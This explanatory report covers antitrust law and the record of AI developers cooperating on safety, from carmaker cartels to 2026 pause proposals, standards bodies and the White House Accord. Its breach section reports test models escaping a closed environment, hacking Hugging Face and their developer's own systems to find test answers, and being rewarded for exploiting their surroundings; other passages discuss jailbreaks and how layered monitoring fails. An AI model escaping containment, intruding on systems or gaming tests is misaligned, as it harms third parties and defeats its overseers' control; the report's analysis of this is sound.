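Companies can't justify collusion by pointing to public safety. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Securities dealers, by contrast, can discipline one another because Congress authorised their association to do so.

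### The smog pact

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. American carmakers began working on the problem jointly in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. A good device could spread quickly under this agreement, but a company that spent heavily on research could not gain a lead, because its rivals would get the results for free.

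In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to its complaint, the companies had promised to install new devices only on a date they had all agreed on. They assessed outsiders' inventions together, and if one company bought the rights to an invention, the others were to get the same terms. An inventor with a better device could not start a bidding war, because no carmaker would gain an advantage over the others by buying it.

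The complaint accused the carmakers of delaying specific pollution controls. One was a device that returned fumes leaking from the crankcase to the cylinders to be burned. Carmakers fitted it to 1961 models in California, but the government said they agreed to withhold it from the rest of the country until the 1963 models, a year later than necessary. The government also said that in 1964 they agreed to tell California they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two devices. In June 1964 it approved four, all from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then equipped their 1966 models with their own systems. This reversal is better evidence of deliberate delay than the patent pool is, although the threat of losing business to suppliers may also have sped up the engineering.

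The companies denied the charges and settled in October 1969. They paid no fine and admitted nothing, but a court order ended the pact, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license the pooled patents free to anyone who asked. Because there was no trial, no court decided how much the pact had delayed the controls. States and cities later sued unsuccessfully to make the companies fit controls to older cars.

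The carmakers could have shared patents without colluding if they had dropped the common installation date. Each company could then have fitted a device as soon as it was ready, and customers or regulators could have asked the others why they were slower.

### Clean, but no cleaner than the law required

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

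Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly to discuss the technology. The European Commission found that from June 2009 to October 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel on one filling and how much AdBlue it would use on average. Each company therefore knew that its rivals would not try to sell a cleaner car by using more AdBlue. The Commission said the companies had the technology to do better than the law required but had avoided competing to use it.

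Daimler revealed the arrangement and escaped a fine of about €727 million. In July 2021 the Commission fined the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. All the companies admitted taking part. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this was its first cartel decision based only on holding back technical development, without any price-fixing. It did not have to measure the effect on air quality, since European law treats some agreements as harmful by their nature. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software.

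The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. These measures made the technology cheaper or easier to use without limiting how well any car could clean its exhaust.

Both groups of carmakers had set a maximum level of safety. The 2016 pledge on automatic brakes set a minimum, which Toyota and Volvo were free to exceed. But companies can misuse minimum standards too. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with about 230 recruits to stop its electrical code from approving plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard and won by four votes. But a jury found that they had unlawfully restrained trade, and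 in 1988 the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity.

### Can AI companies agree to wait?

A pause in AI development fits neither pattern neatly. Unlike the carmakers, which held back a remedy, AI companies would hold back the product that might cause the harm. A court could still treat the pause as a restriction on output, since customers would get fewer new models or get them later. The leading companies might also profit by selling their existing models for longer and spending less on new ones.

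The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead's 2025 paper goes through four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If they sign a contract to stop together, they risk *per se* condemnation.
- If each hires the same auditor and promises to stop when any company's model fails, they have a better chance of a hearing under the rule of reason.
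- If a law orders them to stop, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that a contract to pause needs firm commitments, ways to check them and consequences for cheating, but these terms also help a plaintiff prove that a restrictive agreement exists.

Most of the shallower cooperation looks much safer legally. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports and testing one another's models would probably survive a legal challenge. A federal law lets companies that register a joint research venture have it judged under the rule of reason, and limits their liability to actual rather than triple damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it may not cover a pause.

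### The Banks-Schiff bill

The question became urgent in 2026, when leaders of several AI companies supported slowing the most advanced work. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to slow down together, so other companies may have disagreed with OpenAI or wanted more than it was describing.

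Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a narrower one in July. Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and lists Google as a supporter. The proposal would cover six kinds of danger, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, AI that improves itself dangerously, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

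The bill would let companies not only share information but also agree to delay or limit the development and release of AI, according to the text that Schiff and Banks filed as an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The companies would first have to tell the Attorney General in writing which danger they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need permission. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose.

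These conditions would have caught the smog pact if the carmakers' private records contradicted their public reasons. But the text's explicit warning against price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the part on sharing information, not the part on delays. The text would also exempt the notices from disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn that a delay had been agreed. And an exemption in American law would not bind the European Commission.

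The exemption had not become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still working on the defence bill, and its place in that bill was uncertain. The Senate received the amendment on July 13 and set it aside for possible later action without adopting it. A separate House version, U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee ten days later with nine sponsors from both parties. In mid-September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Senate bill had become part of the defence bill. Two days later Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations, which leaves open whether they had kept it. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,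 compare the version of the defence bill passed by the full House with one passed by a Senate committee.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

The best evidence that fear of antitrust law blocks useful cooperation concerns distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. American companies say Chinese competitors do this to them on a large scale. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that six large AI companies belong to, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes this testimony in support of the bill. Its authors helped shape the bill, so they have an interest in the argument, but the example is still persuasive. Stopping distillation would protect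 every member's profits, so if the companies held back even there, they probably weren't just using antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate.

Fear of antitrust law has delayed cooperation before. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies found that lawyers were warning companies against sharing information on cyber attacks. The agencies announced that such sharing was generally acceptable, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. Just Security says this made the law much clearer, but gives no figures on whether companies then shared more. For AI companies, the law became less clear in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors. The agencies asked for advice on new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket.

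Companies can also risk an investigation when they agree to do more for the public. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted stricter emissions limits in a deal with California, which was fighting a federal plan to relax limits. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and dropped it about five months later without bringing a case.

On the other side, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The companies' conduct gives this suspicion some support. Any of them could have described a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and asked whether it would sue, but Felstead found in 2025 that none seemed to have done so. The department may take months to reply, or decline to say, which could leave a company worse off. But a delay of months is a poor excuse for companies that had been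 complaining about the uncertainty for years. The law had not changed when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their safety talks in 2026, but the companies had become more willing to cooperate.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption but want the agencies to issue guidance. This was the majority view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of an unstated number of experts. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the debate suggests. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though, and it would help companies less with coordinating a pause than with sharing test results.

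Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state could offer stronger protection. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has let states replace competition with regulation in some industries. But the state must have a clear policy and actively supervise what private companies do under it, so it would need officials able to judge whether a delay was justified.

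Fear of legal trouble is therefore a good explanation for why companies have not signed an agreement to pause, but a weaker one for why some do not share accident reports or test one another's models. When a company refuses to pause, it is hard to tell whether it fears a lawsuit or losing the race, because either fear would lead it to refuse. The bill would help to distinguish the two motives. Companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent", says Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

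## What AI developers agreed before July 2026

AI developers had been cooperating on safety for three years before the Hugging Face breach. No frontier AI developer had a visible disaster in that time, so the period shows how much these rivals would cooperate without one.

| Arrangement | Who took part | Deepest step reached | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Common standards, loosely worded | A government request |
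| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4 companies, later 6 | Common standards | The same government attention |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies in the end | Common standards | An international summit |
| Forum's sharing agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's 6 members | Shared information | Earlier promises and common threats |
| Cross-tests, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Mutual inspection, in a very limited form | No outside trigger found |
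| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic and about 50 partners | Shared access to a model | The model's hacking ability |

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple a year later. The commitments included having testers attack the companies' models to find flaws, sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, and guarding model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

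The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

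Every company had published what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Evidence of less visible work was much rarer. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. Some high scores are also misleading, because several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound when they had no models that produced either.

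Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit safety body, in the same month as the first commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The commitments included establishing or joining a body for sharing information, so the Forum was partly a way to keep that promise. Its six members averaged 74 percent in Wang and colleagues' scoring, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but the gap could also reflect that its members were six of the first seven signatories and include some of the world's largest companies. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed any company's conduct.

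At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the company's threshold. This resembles a limit on pace, the fifth step of depth. But each company chose its own threshold, judged its own models and could rewrite its framework later, so the rivals had not agreed on a common limit.

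The law firm Freshfields says the thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Late that year, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised far more by adopting commitments their competitors had already made. The median score on measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 percent.

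These figures measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. They are not comparable with the White House scores, which measure public evidence of what companies did.

Some written promises also weakened. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it might show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a company publishes an explanation for such a change, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or is simply backing away from its promise.

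Penalties came from a legislature, as they had for electric utilities. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and vaguer frameworks are harder to violate.

### What the members told one another

The Forum's members did not sign a formal agreement on sharing information until March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

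- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The members did not include xAI, which Stelling and colleagues count among the five leading developers, or any Chinese company.

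In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the information to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. But the Forum did not say how much they had shared, or give an example of a company fixing a flaw because a rival had warned it, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own account. Airlines, by contrast, can point to specific hazards they found by pooling their data.

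The Frontier Model Forum also worked on common standards. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme for deciding which results of biological safety tests to publish, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. It also describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Neither the scheme nor the consensus was binding on members.

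In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation of their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg. Distillation also threatens the companies' profits, so this exchange is little evidence of how much they would do for safety alone.

A month later the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

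### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four models then available in ChatGPT. Each company switched off some of the outside filters that would have interfered with the other's tests.

The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. The Claude models were good at keeping instructions secret when users tried to extract them, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. VentureBeat reports that both companies found general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than models that reason before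 they answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models were a kind of mutual inspection, but much shallower than the nuclear operators' inspections. INPO's inspectors work inside the plant, whereas OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface that customers use. The companies tested only models already released, so neither could warn the other before a launch, and a bad result carried no penalty.

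It is also unclear how much effect the results had. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings largely matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model before publishing the results. The exercise may have been more useful as practice, since OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and suggested that standard tools would make the next round easier.

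No accident or government deadline explains why the two companies inspected each other. Their decision is therefore the best evidence that rival developers will do so out of foresight, although the two companies risked little beyond some embarrassment.

### A model kept from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared its model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, instead of everyone, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

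Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the launch partners, and all three compete with Anthropic in AI. OpenAI and Meta are not listed. The partners could use the model, which is different from learning how Anthropic had built it. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The number overstates how much safer the software had become, because flaws still have to be repaired after they are found.

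Anthropic decided on its own to hold back a finished model, a costly step that slows the spread of a dangerous ability. Glasswing was closer to a company lending its rivals a safety tool than to an agreement among rivals to delay releases.

Anthropic acted on what Mythos could do, before anyone had used it in a disaster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues that this demonstration was persuasive where years of forecasts had not been. Earlier, he writes, it was hard to get most companies and policymakers to accept anything but a hands-off approach. By June 2026 he saw other developers adopting positions that Anthropic had long held, and the White House had issued an order on AI security. Amodei was promoting his own company's proposals for regulation, so he had reason to present Mythos as a turning point. If he is right, a convincing test can partly substitute for a warning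 shot. By June, however, the demonstration had led companies to support more government action but not to reach any deeper agreement with one another.

### Permission to do less if a rival does

Several companies have also written into their safety policies what they may do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, covers the case in which another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

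- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

Anthropic's policy once had a similar escape clause, alongside a promise to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to act in line with them only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

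Other companies compare themselves with rivals less openly. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's strictest threshold applies only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a particular threat.

The argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The racing version of the five-firm example supports this, because a firm that took the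 precaution alone became less likely to win.

The main objection to the clauses is that they let one careless company lower the standard for everyone. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 30. All four could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the fifth. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

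Another problem with comparing each new model with those already available is that small increases in risk accumulate. If five companies in turn each add 5 percent to the existing risk, the total rises by 28 percent, although each can truthfully say it added little. After a second round, the total is 63 percent above its original level.

The clauses also damage trust. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Rivals have the same reason to doubt Anthropic's next promise. But Anthropic explained its change at length, and a promise that a company expects to abandon under pressure also gives rivals little assurance.

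Anthropic's version is more useful for cooperation than OpenAI's, because it offers to do more if others do more. Before Rana Plaza, the clothing brands' agreement in Bangladesh was conditional in the same way. A conditional offer works only if rivals make matching offers and each can see whether the others are keeping their side. The Forum's agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous abilities, but it does not provide for members to check one another's safeguards.

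### Foresight or government attention?

Government attention explains the timing of the first three arrangements well. The White House obtained the 2023 commitments, companies announced the Forum the same month, and the Seoul commitments were made at an intergovernmental summit. Foresight alone would have given the companies no particular reason to act on those dates.

Government pressure explains the later arrangements less well. By March 2025 a new American administration had revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety, but the Forum's members still signed their sharing agreement. They had started work on it a year earlier, and it fulfilled a promise from 2023, so government pressure may have had a delayed effect. That does not explain the cross-tests or Glasswing, which the companies started themselves. Much of the government's attention to Glasswing came after it began.

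Rivals cooperated without a disaster, and sometimes without an obvious push from government. But none of these arrangements set a common limit on development or let competitors penalise one another. Only the cross-tests, in which two companies tested each other's models, went beyond sharing information and setting standards, and those models were already on sale.

Amodei attributes this shallowness to uncertainty. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the most important dangers. That is a good reason to begin by sharing information, but it does not explain why Anthropic later gave up its promise to pause. The company did so in February 2026, when the dangers were becoming clearer, and said it was because its competitors might not stop.

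## What AI developers did after the Hugging Face breach

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an accident at a competitor gave every frontier AI developer a new reason to consider slowing down together.

### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a closed environment, with models it had deliberately made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release and has since switched off.

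The harm was limited. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset. The models also got into four accounts on other companies' services. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI's agents also got into part of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

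The breach did little harm, so it was a warning rather than a visible disaster. It is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its own tests, but it may be weak evidence of how an ordinary product would behave, because OpenAI had told the models to hack and had weakened their refusals. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. About a month before an alarm went off on June 27, one of its teams had seen agents going online without permission. The staff on duty when the alarm went off decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work. In one case, a model copied the answer it was supposed to work out and was rewarded for success.

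### Five months of responses

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 14 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry standards body |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown AI system |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| By September 9 | An Anthropic researcher resigns and warns of extinction |
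| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress |
| September 15 | OpenAI confirms talks with Anthropic and Google |
| September 24 | The Information describes the planned standards body |
| September 29 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| November 30 | OpenAI's leaders propose agreed limits on AI's abilities |
| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines under the accord |
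| December 4 | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies to OpenAI's proposal |

Two days after OpenAI's admission, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra.

The public paid more attention in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years.

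A few days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other is the breach. Amodei concedes that it did minimal economic damage, but fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asks every developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

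The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, regardless of what its rivals did. The second step needs an agreement among competitors, and Amodei says parts of it would need government support for legal reasons.

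Amodei also says he saw little value in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study in the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong that a slowdown giving them another year or two to work could greatly reduce the danger.

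Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though his endorsement was not disinterested, since his company sells computing capacity to Anthropic. Trent adds that Hassabis also agreed. None of them had yet promised to slow down by a specific amount.

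### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already in talks to create a joint standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15 in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

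The Authority would have four main tasks, according to an account of that report by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*:

- supporting outside tests of models before their release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding who is qualified to audit a developer

Specific practices would make the loosely worded commitments of 2023 and 2024 easier to check. Incident reports could help developers learn from one another's failures. If a rival had known in June what OpenAI's staff had seen, it could have checked its own tests for the same behaviour.

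The planners had not decided whether the Authority would also test models itself. A centre in the US Department of Commerce already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that the centre had the resources to keep up. If the Authority did its own tests, it would reach the third step of depth, inspection, though the inspectors would be professional staff rather than visiting competitors. Otherwise it would only set common standards.

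The Authority's powers were even less clear. The companies modeled the plan on FINRA, which can put a securities firm out of business, but Stan reports that nobody had set out how the Authority would enforce anything. Expulsion alone would be a weak penalty, because an expelled developer could still sell AI. The gene synthesis companies' consortium has the same problem.

Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many of the developers that let anyone download their models. The standards could cover these companies later if their models passed a capability threshold, which the Authority would set. Some people in the industry feared that this would let three leading companies set terms for competitors that had no part in writing them.

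The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming the Authority's chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group was also considering Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a scientific adviser. METR is a non-profit that assesses AI models and helped to examine OpenAI's breach, and Amodei names it as the kind of evaluator companies should admit. If Barnes took the post while still running METR, the Authority would have an adviser with a stake in its rules on auditors.

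Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the draft did not win enough support within the administration. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections. The companies could not get federal oversight for the time being, so they went ahead without it.

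In early December the Authority was still a plan, with its target date a few weeks away.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which runs Musk's AI business. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

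Each of these layers is meant to catch what the previous one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four misses a fifth of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, all four miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of them, or 0.16 percent. But if the monitoring team, the auditor and the board all rely on the same faulty information from the engineers, they may add very little protection. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June, but people judged it harmless. An auditor who had read only their conclusion might have agreed.

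The Accord set no dates at first. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan reports:

| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a plan and timetable by December 31, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team by December 31 |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by December 31 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027 |

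A company could meet every one of these deadlines without changing how it builds or tests a model. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The deadlines also don't require the six companies to adopt the same standards. Each company picks its own auditor, as offshore oil operators do, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

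The Accord is voluntary, and the published commitments include no penalty for missing a deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said at the signing that the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

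The list of signatories also suggests that the Accord requires little of its members. Meta and Nvidia signed it, although their chief executives had opposed the public-private regulator. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies needed to build public confidence that the technology worked as intended. The Accord does have broader support than the Authority. Its six signatories include Musk's company, which did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which are Forum members.

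The Accord is hard to place above the second step on the scale of depth. It adds outside audits, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but competitors do not inspect one another or see one another's audit results. By early December, its main effect was to give the public specific dates on which to ask each company whether it had kept its promises.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders made a much more ambitious proposal on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people)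 than give up human control.

An agreement of this kind would reach the fifth step of depth. It would need a measure that every company accepts, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability *p* to each word that actually comes next. Its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*).

If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its perplexity over those two words is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity, and no company could go below it without proving that its safeguards were ready.

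Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can compute on an agreed set of texts. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

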